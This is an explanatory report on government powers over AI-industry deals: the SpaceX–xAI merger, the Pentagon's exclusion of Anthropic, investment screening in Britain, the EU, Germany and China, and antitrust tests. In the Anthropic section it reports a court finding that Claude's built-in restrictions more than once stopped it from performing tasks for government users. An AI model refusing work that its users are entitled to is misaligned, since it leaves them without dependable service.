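A company needs a facility clearance to work on classified contracts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, checks for foreign ownership, control or influence, because a foreign interest could direct the company's management in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work.

The agency can require protections in proportion to the foreign influence. If a foreign investor has a small stake and no seat on the board, a board resolution that bars the investor from classified information may be enough. If a foreign company owns the contractor outright, it may have to hand control of the business to cleared American citizens under a proxy agreement. A contractor that refuses can lose the clearance it needs to do classified work.

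On 5 February 2026, three days after the xAI merger, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about alleged Chinese investment in SpaceX. Their letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) relies on press reports and court testimony. An investor close to the company's management had reportedly testified to buying SpaceX shares several times with Chinese money routed through the Caribbean, and some Chinese investors reportedly appeared directly on SpaceX's shareholder list. In 2021, investors from the Chinese-owned LEO Group tried to put $50 million into SpaceX, which cancelled the deal after it became public.

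The senators asked how many shares investors with ties to China held, whether those investors could see nonpublic information, and whether the Pentagon had reviewed SpaceX for foreign influence. They cited section 819 of the defence authorisation act for 2021, under which the department must examine contractors' compliance with the foreign ownership rules. They also asked whether officials had consulted CFIUS, and wanted answers by 20 February.

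The letter acknowledges that nobody outside SpaceX knew how large the Chinese holdings were or whether they brought any influence. Ownership alone probably wouldn't have given these investors much influence, because Musk controlled most of the votes. Access to information is a more realistic worry. An investor can learn about a contract or a supply chain without having a vote, and concealed ownership makes it harder for DCSA to find out who has that access.

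The senators said that the purchase of xAI made their questions more pressing, but they didn't ask Hegseth to stop the purchase, and the foreign ownership rules wouldn't have let him. DCSA could have protected SpaceX's classified work from a Chinese shareholder, but it had no authority to decide whether an American rocket company should also own a frontier developer.

### Contracts and licences

Federal law generally forbids a contractor to transfer a government contract to another company. If a buyer directly takes over the contractor's assets and contracts, it needs the government to sign a novation agreement accepting it as the new contractor. An official can refuse, in which case the original company remains responsible for the work.

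This rule has little effect on purchases of shares, because the company that signed the contract still exists. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2026) noted that SpaceX kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary, so both companies could keep their contracts without a novation. Companies often use this structure for tax reasons and to keep the target's liabilities separate, so it is not evidence that SpaceX was trying to avoid the Pentagon. An agency that objected to the merger could still end most contracts for its own convenience or decline to renew them.

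The FCC has a stronger power, since it must approve any transfer of control over a company that holds communications licences. It applies a broad public interest test that can include national security, even when the buyer is American. If Google tried to buy SpaceX, the FCC could refuse to let it take over the Starlink licences, which would probably end the deal. But when SpaceX bought xAI, Musk controlled SpaceX both before and after, so control of its licences didn't change. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on communications licences as Starlink does, so the FCC would have little power to stop a cloud provider from buying one of them.

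The FCC has to approve SpaceX's orbital data centres. It accepted the company's application three days after the merger and asked for public comments by 6 March. It can attach conditions to the satellites, but its review covers spectrum and orbits and comes too late to prevent the merger.

### Excluding a supplier: the Anthropic case

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which did not involve a merger, shows how far the government can go against an American developer by using its power as a customer.

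Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday in late February 2026 to agree, and it refused. According to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026), Hegseth then wrote on social media that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

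Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have been disastrous for Anthropic, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic, one of their largest customers. The government's lawyers later described a much narrower ban. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an article from the law firm Wiley, reports the lawyers' assurance that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

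The Pentagon had invoked two laws against supply-chain risks, each with its own route to court:

| Law | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 of title 10, on defence procurement | Federal district court in San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation in March 2026 and struck it down on 27 August |
| Section 4713 of title 41, on federal procurement generally | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | A panel upheld the designation by 2–1 on 25 September |

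Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted officials kept seeking work with the company after the designation, which made little sense if they feared sabotage. Lin wrote that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics."

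In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated the same dispute as one over contract terms. Under section 4713, an agency head can exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works, but must also find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The court held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, and that doing so did not violate the company's freedom of speech.

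The two rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now, but they give conflicting accounts of the Pentagon's motive. Katsas had good evidence that Claude might refuse a military task. It is less clear that Congress meant "manipulate" to cover limits that a supplier openly writes into its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The government can reply that when software stops working, the cause makes no difference to the soldier using it.

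On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026), though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The government was also likely to appeal against Lin's August ruling.

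If the September ruling survives, the Pentagon could use the same power after a merger, for instance by excluding Grok from its systems if it distrusted the way SpaceX ran xAI. But it can only credibly threaten to exclude suppliers it can replace. Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI agreed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic. Nobody could take over most of SpaceX's launches that quickly. The company accounted for about 83% of all spacecraft launches in 2024, according to the senators' letter.

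SpaceX also has something to lose, since the US government provides about a fifth of its revenue, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). But when Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts during his falling-out with Musk in June 2025, he did not follow through.

### Should security review cover domestic mergers?

The Pentagon has asked for more power over mergers before. In 2015 the antitrust authorities allowed Lockheed Martin to buy the helicopter maker Sikorsky. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, worried that even mergers that didn't remove a direct competitor were making the largest defence companies too powerful, and he wanted Congress to give the department its own authority over such deals. The Justice Department and the FTC answered in a 2016 joint statement that existing law already let them consider military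 innovation and the number of suppliers. JD Supra reported that this ended the Pentagon's request.

Congress could revive the idea for AI. It could let CFIUS review domestic mergers that involve a frontier developer, much as Britain's National Security and Investment Act covers British buyers. It could instead let the defense secretary set conditions on mergers of designated suppliers, as Kendall's proposal might have done. The smallest change would be to require merging companies to notify the Pentagon even when their deal is exempt from HSR filing.

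Supporters of a wider review can point out that the theft of model weights and reliance on a single supplier are dangers no matter who owns the company. Officials have the most leverage before a deal closes. They could have asked SpaceX to guarantee launches for the Pentagon and to keep xAI's debts separate from the launch business. After closing, their main remaining threat is to stop buying from the company, which would be least convincing when the military needed the supplier most. A review with deadlines and written findings might also be fairer than an order issued on social media.

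The main objection is that a president could use the power to punish critics or reward friends. Lin found that officials had already used a procurement law to punish Anthropic. A company waiting for approval of a $60 billion merger would find it even harder to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. The Pentagon is a large customer too, and might favour a merger that suited its programmes over one that was better for the public. It can already ask for guaranteed service and financial safeguards in its contracts, though a supplier with no rivals can refuse.

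A duty to notify the Pentagon of mergers like SpaceX's with xAI is easier to justify than a government power to block them. Notification would close an accidental gap between two filing rules, cost the companies very little and give officials time to negotiate. Justifying a veto would require evidence of serious harm that contracts and antitrust law could not have prevented, and nobody has yet produced such evidence about SpaceX and xAI. If Congress did go further, it could limit the risk of abuse by letting officials impose conditions on a merger but not block it, and by requiring them to give written reasons that a court could examine.

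## Investment screening in Britain, the European Union and China

British ministers can stop a purchase on national security grounds whether the buyer is British or foreign. Congress has not given CFIUS that power over domestic mergers. EU states mostly screen investors from outside the EU, under national laws that a new regulation will make more similar. China's system covers foreign investment in China, but in 2026 officials used it to undo an American company's purchase of a business based in Singapore.

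### What the British Act covers

Until 2022, British ministers could intervene in a takeover on security grounds only through merger law, as they did when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gave them a separate system. A buyer must now get approval before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain sensitive work in Britain. It also needs approval before passing 50%, reaching 75%, or gaining enough votes to pass or block shareholders' resolutions. The UK government's *guidance on notifiable acquisitions* lists 17 sectors, including AI, data infrastructure and critical suppliers to government. A deal completed without the required approval is void, and the buyer may have committed a crime.

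Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, including those that give a buyer material influence over a company or control of an asset. The Act's examples of assets include source code, algorithms and trade secrets, and a buyer gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it. Ministers could therefore call in a licence to a developer's model, provided the model has some use in Britain. Deals like Microsoft's with Inflection and Nvidia's with Groq, which are awkward for competition authorities, fall under the British security law fairly easily.

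The asset rules also cover land and equipment in Britain, so ministers could probably call in a ten-year lease of a British data centre. It is less clear that they could call in an ordinary cloud contract, because the customer buys a service and gets no rights over particular machines.

The National Security and Investment Act covers a foreign company if it operates in Britain or supplies anyone there. Ministers could therefore have called in SpaceX's purchase of xAI for review, because British customers use xAI's Grok models. Amazon's stake in Anthropic would stay below 25% even if Amazon converted all its notes, so ministers could examine it only if it gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic.

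Britain treats options to buy a company more flexibly than the American filing rules do. An option does not automatically count as a planned acquisition, but ministers can consider how likely the holder is to use it. If they thought SpaceX was likely to exercise its April 2026 option to buy Cursor, they did not have to wait until June to call the deal in.

### Deadlines and grounds for intervention

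Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. If they call it in, they have a further 30 working days, which ministers can extend by 45, and then again if the buyer agrees. The count pauses while officials wait for information they have demanded. In cases that ended in an order, the median time from notification to order was 122 working days, or nearly six months, according to Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026).

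If the parties completed a deal without notifying the government, British ministers can call it in for review within six months of learning of it, but no later than five years after completion. The five-year limit doesn't apply if notification was compulsory.

A minister can block a deal or attach conditions only if satisfied that a risk to national security is more likely than not, and that doing so is necessary and proportionate. The UK government's *Statement for the purposes of section 3* (2024), which explains how ministers use the call-in power, divides the risk into what the target does, who the buyer is, and how much control the buyer gets. One of its examples is a British fund buying 49% of a British AI start-up whose technology could have military uses. Ministers might call in the deal even though the fund seems harmless, because the technology is so sensitive and the fund's ultimate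 owners are unclear.

The statement also mentions British buyers with poor information security, and acquisitions that create a dangerous dependency. A minister can act on either risk even if no foreign shareholder is involved.

### How often Britain intervenes

The British government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026). It called in 60 deals, six of which nobody had notified. Nine deals ended in a final order, down from 17 the year before. Only one of those orders was a prohibition, blocking a joint venture through which a Chinese company would have acquired assets from Versarien, a British graphene maker.

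Buyers linked to Britain accounted for 52% of call-ins and five of the nine orders, while buyers linked to China accounted for 30% and three. Clifford Chance takes this as evidence that the Act isn't aimed at foreigners. That describes the law correctly, but the figures exaggerate the point because one deal can have several buyers and one buyer can have links to several countries. A British fund with Chinese money behind it, for example, counts under both countries. In *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Dan Spacie argues that China still attracts disproportionate scrutiny.

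Few publicly known interventions have involved AI. Officials called in deals in every sector except synthetic biology, so at least one involved AI, but none of the nine orders did. Three of the orders concerned data infrastructure. Outsiders can't find out which AI deals ministers examined and cleared, because the government publishes notices of final orders but doesn't have to publish anything about a deal before making such an order.

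### A narrower AI sector and a wider one for data centres

The current AI category covers companies that develop or produce AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer with staff in Britain probably qualifies, because its general-purpose models can be used for at least identification or tracking and cyber security. Many companies whose work has little to do with national security probably qualify too.

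In March 2026 the UK government, responding to its consultation on notifiable acquisitions, promised to focus the AI category on companies that create or modify AI systems. Companies that only use off-the-shelf or licensed AI would no longer have to notify. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, which would have separated frontier developers from smaller ones, but the promised changes did not include one.

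The government plans to do the opposite for data infrastructure. The new category would cover every data centre operated by a third party and some cloud providers. The government rejected a minimum size because a small data centre can be critical and one buyer could acquire many of them. If both changes go ahead, buying more than 25% of a British data-centre company, or of a company that trains models in Britain, will generally need approval. The changes need secondary legislation, which the government had not passed when Spacie wrote in late September.

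### National decisions under EU rules

In the EU, each national government decides whether to allow a foreign investment. Under the existing 2019 regulation, governments notify one another and the European Commission of the deals they are screening. The Commission can give an opinion, and other governments can comment, but none of them can overrule the country where the target is.

Regulation 2026/1386 keeps that division of power. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply in full from 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The new EU FDI screening regulation*. Its best-known requirement, that every member state have a screening system, will change little because all 27 already have one, according to Jones Day's *Foreign Investment Screening in the EU* (2026). Cyprus was the last to introduce one, in April. Barth, Kemp and Coleman, of the law firm Linklaters, expect a bigger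 change from the rules on which deals governments must screen.

For AI, three of the new rules matter most.

- **Prior approval.** Governments must require it when a foreign investor buys into a company that produces, researches or develops the AI technologies listed in the regulation's annex, as Baker McKenzie's *European Union Council backs major reform of investment screening* (2026) explains. A buyer will no longer be able to count on some member states leaving AI out.
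- **European subsidiaries.** The rules cover investors based in the EU that someone outside it controls. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that the 2019 regulation generally did not cover such investors, in a case about a Hungarian gravel quarry. Under the new rules, an American cloud provider can't escape screening by buying a French developer through its Irish subsidiary.
- **Completed deals.** Governments must be able to call in deals that nobody notified. The period can run from at least 15 months to five years after completion, according to Arthur Cox's *FDI screening in Ireland*.

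Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI screening regulation*, written before the final text came out, describes the agreed scope of "AI technologies" as only general-purpose AI with relevance to space or defence. A start-up that helps supermarkets predict demand would fall outside it. Frontier models are harder to place because almost any capable general model has some military use, and "relevance" could mean an existing defence contract or just a possible application. Governments may set stricter rules than the EU minimum, so the boundary could vary from country to country.

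The Commission has no veto under the new regulation either. If Italy were willing to let a foreign cloud provider buy an Italian developer whose models German ministries used, Germany could object to the sale but not block it. In a joint declaration, which creates no powers, the Commission and the European Parliament recognised the need for more action on conditions that avoid "strategic dependencies within the Union", according to Mondaq's *A further step towards EU coordinated foreign direct investment screening*.

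Some governments already worry about American buyers. On 25 May 2026 the Dutch government prohibited the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, the cloud provider that hosts the Netherlands' digital identity platform.

### German thresholds and deadlines

Germany's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy reviews foreign investments. For most industries, it can examine only buyers from outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association, a group that includes Switzerland and Norway. For weapons and some other military goods, it can examine any foreign buyer.

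| Share of votes | German companies covered | Must the buyer notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Defence companies, critical infrastructure and larger cloud providers | Yes |
| 20% | Listed technologies, including some AI | Yes |
| 25% | Any other company | No, but the ministry can open a review |

The 20% category covers only self-improving AI systems that someone could use for cyberattacks, for impersonating people to spread disinformation, or for certain kinds of surveillance. Large language models could easily fit the second description, though the drafters probably had more specialised products in mind. The ministry can also review a smaller holding if board seats, vetoes or access to information give the investor as much influence as a stake above the threshold would.

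The ministry has two months from learning of a signed contract to decide whether to open an in-depth review. That review can take another four months once the ministry has the full documents, and longer if the case is complicated. If nobody notifies the deal, the ministry can open a review up to five years after signing. It handled roughly 250 to 300 cases a year between 2021 and 2024, and prohibitions were rare.

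A buyer taking a 20% stake in a German developer may therefore have to notify the government and wait for clearance. A buyer taking the same stake in a British developer has no duty to notify, but the government could still call in the deal if the stake brought material influence over the developer.

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

In April 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere and the German AI company Aleph Alpha announced a merger with both governments' support. They presented it as a way for European and Canadian customers to rely less on American technology. The companies signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal* (Potter, 2026) reports that the deal still needed regulatory approval before it could close.

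The most obvious approval for Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is Germany's. Cohere is a non-EU buyer and is taking over all of Aleph Alpha, which exceeds every German screening threshold. The parties must notify the economy ministry if Aleph Alpha's software falls in the listed AI category, and the ministry can review the merger even if it doesn't.

Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will also invest €500 million and supply compute through its cloud business, StackIT, according to CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). The arrangement resembles Amazon's with Anthropic on a smaller scale. Canada can review foreign minority investments on security grounds, so it may need to examine Schwarz's investment, while Germany needs to examine Cohere's purchase of Aleph Alpha.

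The merger itself may not need competition approval. Cohere's annual recurring revenue is about $240 million, and Aleph Alpha earned less than €1 million in 2023. Together they would fall below the EU thresholds and Germany's, which require combined worldwide turnover above €500 million even for high-priced deals. Schwarz's sales are far above that figure, so its investment might need a filing if it gave Schwarz significant influence over the merged company.

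Critics object that Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha is a takeover of Germany's leading AI developer, and the terms largely support them. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI giants* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer. *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) gives a value of about $20 billion, which almost certainly refers to the two companies combined, and most of it must come from Cohere.

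Germany has less to lose from the takeover than it might seem, because Aleph Alpha had already given up developing frontier models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. It was unlikely to free German ministries from American suppliers on its own, but it might do so with Cohere's models and StackIT's data centres, at least for those that don't need the most capable models.

Whether Germany would keep that benefit depends on the terms. Cohere (2026) promises "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", and the details of those safeguards matter more than the second headquarters. A German right to object to a later sale would be valuable, because Cohere's backers include the American companies Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce, and a larger American company might one day want to buy the business. A commitment to keep researchers in Heidelberg would be less useful,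 since they could leave. The German ministry would do well to settle these terms before approving the deal, while the companies still need its consent.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that can browse the internet, write reports and do similar tasks. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Butterfly Effect isn't a frontier developer, but what happened to it is a warning to any Chinese-founded AI company that hopes to sell itself to an American one.

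| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | Butterfly Effect launches Manus |
| May 2025 | The American venture capital firm Benchmark leads a $75 million investment |
| Summer 2025 | The company closes its Chinese offices, lays off staff and moves to Singapore |
| 29 December 2025 | Meta acquires Manus for more than $2 billion |
| January 2026 | Chinese authorities open a review |
| 27 April 2026 | The review office prohibits the acquisition and orders the parties to undo it |
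| By 12 June 2026 | Meta cuts operational and data-sharing ties |
| 11 August 2026 | Manus says it will become independent again |

Butterfly Effect re-incorporated in Singapore for commercial reasons. The move helped it get around American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI companies, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). It also made the company easier for Meta to buy. ChinaTechNews.com's *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law".

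China's Ministry of Commerce opened the review within days of the purchase. It first said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and Chinese investment abroad. During the review, Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus founders from leaving the country. The foreign investment security review office under the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued the decision on 27 April. The one-sentence decision did not explain what danger the acquisition posed or why Chinese law applied to a sale in Singapore.

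### China's claim over a Singapore company

China's security review rules, in force since January 2021, apply to foreign investment made "directly or indirectly" in China. A foreign buyer must file with the review office before it takes control of a Chinese business in important information technology or certain other sensitive fields. If the buyer completes a prohibited deal, the office can make it sell the shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the deal.

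The office's best argument rests on the word "indirectly". A buyer can indirectly acquire a business in China by buying its parent company abroad, and most countries would review such a purchase. If Butterfly Effect still had Chinese subsidiaries or assets when Meta bought it, the office's claim would be fairly conventional.

Lawyers find the scope unclear because the order is also consistent with much broader theories. The office may have reasoned that engineers in Beijing and Wuhan created the technology, so selling it abroad counted as taking it out of China even though the company had already left. Or it may have given weight to the founders' Chinese citizenship. A start-up could avoid review under the conventional theory by closing its last Chinese subsidiary before a sale, but that wouldn't help if review depended on where the technology was created. If the founders' nationality were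 enough, a company that Chinese citizens started in California might also be at risk.

The January announcement mentioned rules on technology exports, but the final decision relied on foreign investment law, which adds to the confusion. An export case would have required officials to identify a restricted technology that had left China without a licence, while a security review let them treat the whole company as the problem. They may have chosen the review for that reason, or because they thought the facts suited foreign investment law better.

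China could enforce its decision even if a Singaporean court would have rejected the legal theory behind it, because the founders were within reach of Chinese police and Meta earns a significant part of its revenue from Chinese companies that advertise abroad. A buyer whose target has no founders, staff or customers in China could resist more easily.

### How far Meta and Manus have separated

Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported in June that Meta had fully severed its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the acquisition on 29 December, and gave them until 23 August to back it up. ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) notes that the company attributed this to regulation "in specific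 parts of the world" without naming the rules.

By early September the founders Xiao Hong, Zhang Tao and Ji Yichao were back in control and calling Manus an "independent agent lab". China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta's $2 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that the company's ownership was still unsettled and mentions discussions about the Chinese technology company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder. If that happened, the review of an American takeover would end with a large Chinese company gaining influence over a start-up that had left China.

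Undoing the purchase can't erase what Meta learned. Its engineers had access to Manus for about four months before China prohibited the deal, and for longer before the companies separated their systems. Chinese officials recovered the company, but probably not all the know-how they wanted to keep from Meta.

### Buyers, reasons and completed deals

| | Britain | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
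| Whose purchases can officials review? | Anyone's, including British buyers' | Mainly those of buyers from outside the EU; any foreign buyer's for defence | Foreign buyers', including indirect investment |
| Must they give reasons? | Yes, in the order and in a published summary, though they can withhold sensitive parts | Yes, to the parties | No public reasons in the Manus case |
| Can they reach completed deals? | Up to five years, and within six months of learning of the deal; no five-year limit if notification was compulsory | Up to five years after signing | Yes, with no published time limit |

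All three governments can undo a completed acquisition. The timing of a review matters more for an AI company than for most targets, because the buyer can copy its weights or retrain its team within weeks. A long review period lets a government act on deals it failed to notice, but does little about technology that has already been transferred. A duty to wait for approval gives stronger protection, and Britain and Germany impose one in their most sensitive sectors.

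The duty to give reasons is useful to companies that had no part in the case. After the Versarien prohibition, the British government published a notice that named the parties and described the deal, as the Act requires. Ministers can remove commercially sensitive or secret material from such a notice, so readers may learn little about the intelligence behind a decision. A court can also review the order. In Germany, a Berlin court annulled a prohibition on procedural grounds in 2023. Chinese law, by contrast, makes security review decisions final.

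A buyer that is unsure whether Britain will review a deal can notify the government voluntarily, and usually gets an answer within 30 working days of the notice being accepted. In Germany, it can ask the ministry for a certificate of non-objection. China's review office also lets parties consult it before filing. After the Manus case, a buyer of any AI company with Chinese roots has good reason to do so, even if the company's headquarters, shares and customers are all outside China.

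## Testing a deal's effect on competition

A competition authority with jurisdiction over a deal first identifies which products compete. The next step depends on whether the merging companies are rivals or one supplies the other. A cloud provider that buys a frontier developer may be both its supplier and its rival, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train their own models.

### Markets for compute, models, distribution and applications

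In competition law, a market is a group of products that customers treat as substitutes. Officials usually test a proposed market by imagining that one company controls everything in it and asking whether that company could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If too many customers would leave, the market is too narrow, and officials add the products those customers would choose instead. Prices for AI models fall so quickly that it makes more sense to ask whether the company could keep prices from falling, or offer a slower or weaker model for the same money.

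| Market | What customers buy | Where the boundary is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Time on AI chips in a data centre | Whether capacity for running models can substitute for capacity to train them |
| Models | Access to a trained model, online or as a download | Whether a cheaper or freely downloadable model can replace a frontier one |
| Distribution | A catalogue where businesses find, test and pay for models | Whether a cloud provider's catalogue competes with the developer's own service |
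| AI applications | Chatbots, coding assistants and other finished products | Whether a general chatbot competes with specialised tools |

These roughly follow the layers in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study that also treats chips as a layer beneath the cloud. The staff warned that they used "market" in its everyday sense and had not defined any legal markets.

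How broadly the market is defined can decide a case. Amazon had about 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Synergy, ahead of Microsoft with 20% and Google with 13%. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of linked chips, which most cloud companies can't offer. In a market limited to that kind of compute, a few suppliers would have much larger shares. Companies seeking approval will argue for the wider market. The best evidence against them is often in their own files, such as a sales team's list of the competitors it expected to bid for a developer's business.

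It is hard to decide how many of Google's chips to count because Google uses many of them for its own models. Officials normally exclude capacity that a company keeps for itself, unless the company would sell it if prices rose. Google's large contract with Anthropic suggests that Google would.

### Which guidelines apply

American officials still use the Merger Guidelines that the Biden administration issued in December 2023. They replaced separate guidelines for mergers between competitors and mergers between suppliers and customers, as Hemli and Java explain in *DOJ and FTC Finalize New Merger Guidelines*. The law firm Vedder found it somewhat surprising that the Trump administration kept them, since no Republican had voted for them. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said he kept them because companies and courts need stability from one administration to the next. In January 2026, FTC lawyer Michael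 Franchak said the guidelines were helping the agency assess AI mergers in a volatile field, according to Brown's *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals* (2026).

The guidelines don't bind judges, though courts often follow them. Nor do the guidelines require officials to sue. The Global Legal Post describes the current enforcers as pragmatic and friendly to deals, so the same guidelines may now lead to fewer lawsuits than in 2024.

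The European Commission announced new merger guidelines on 7 December 2026, but they apply only to mergers that companies notify from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). For mergers notified earlier, the Commission uses its 2004 guidelines if the companies are competitors and its 2008 guidelines if they are not.

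The new EU guidelines give more weight to innovation and investment. For the first time they cover "killer acquisitions", in which a buyer may want to shut down a rival's unfinished product. They also contain an "Innovation Shield" for certain mergers that the Commission considers harmless. The law firm Reed Smith said that the April draft left the legal test unchanged and that the Commission would assess most deals much as before.

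### When rivals merge

Officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share of the market, which gives large companies extra weight, and add up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with many tiny companies scores close to zero.

Suppose five developers have 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the market for frontier models. The HHI is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. If the companies with 20% and 10% merge, their combined 30% contributes 900 instead of 500, so the HHI rises by 400 to 2,650. A quicker way to find the increase is to multiply the two shares and double the result.

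Under the American guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. The merger in the example easily meets both conditions, so the companies would have to rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the EU's 2004 guidelines, the Commission uses the index only to identify mergers that are probably harmless. When the HHI ends up above 2,000, an increase of less than 150 is usually no cause for concern. If the increase is larger, the Commission looks more closely but doesn't presume harm.

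The HHI can exaggerate the harm from a merger. The CMA's figures for visits to chatbot websites imply that Microsoft's Inflection deal could have raised the HHI by as much as 650 points (2 × 65 × 5). The CMA still cleared the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor.

The HHI can also miss harm. If a developer with 30% of the market buys a start-up with 1%, the index rises by only 60 points, even if the start-up has the best new idea in the field. Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* describes the Commission's proposed answer, "dynamic competitive potential". Officials would consider research spending, patents, unfinished products and access to data, and sometimes a price that is high compared with the target's sales. A company with no market share could count as an important competitor. The test suits AI, but it relies on officials' forecasts of which research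 will succeed, and investors with their own money at stake often get such forecasts wrong.

Mergers can reduce competition for workers too. The April draft would let the Commission object if a merger left specialists with fewer possible employers and so lowered their pay, according to the law firm BLOMSTEIN. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a merger between two of them would noticeably narrow the choice of employers for researchers who want to do that work.

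### When a supplier buys a customer

Foreclosure means cutting rivals off from an input or from customers, or giving them worse terms, after a merger. When a cloud provider buys a developer, officials check whether the provider could do this to other developers that rent its data centres, whether it would gain by doing so, and whether competition as a whole would suffer.

The provider's ability to harm a rival depends mainly on the rival's alternatives. Anthropic buys compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so each has less power over it than Microsoft had over OpenAI as its exclusive supplier. The EU's 2008 guidelines treat harm as unlikely if the merged company has less than 30% of each market concerned and the HHI is below 2,000. Amazon receives 29% of all cloud spending, just under the 30% limit, which is one reason the companies and the Commission might argue at length over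 how to define the market. American officials generally infer that a supplier with a share above 50% has something close to monopoly power.

Officials can estimate whether a provider that buys a developer would profit from refusing to serve a rival developer. In an illustrative case, the rival spends $10 billion a year with the provider, which makes a 30% margin on that business and would therefore give up $3 billion a year in profit by refusing. The rival would lose $8 billion of sales because it couldn't replace all the compute. The acquired developer earns a 50% margin on any of those sales it captures, so it would make $4 billion if it captured them all. Refusing is profitable only if the acquired developer captures more than 75% of the lost sales, because 75% of $4 billion is the $3 billion the provider gave up.

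That condition is hard to meet when customers can choose among several other developers. Refusing to deal with a $10 billion customer would usually be a mistake, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions.

If data centres are full, the provider can rent the rival's capacity to someone else. Reselling half of it at the same margin would halve the cost of refusal to $1.5 billion, and the provider would then need to capture only 37.5% of the lost sales to break even. A compute shortage therefore makes foreclosure more attractive. It also makes it harder for the rival to find another supplier.

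The size of the provider's stake matters just as much. A provider that owned 15% of a developer, slightly more than Amazon has in Anthropic, would be entitled to only $600 million of the $4 billion, far less than the $3 billion it would lose. The calculation would also have to include any extra compute it might sell to the developer. Even so, a minority stake gives a provider much less reason than a full takeover to turn away other customers.

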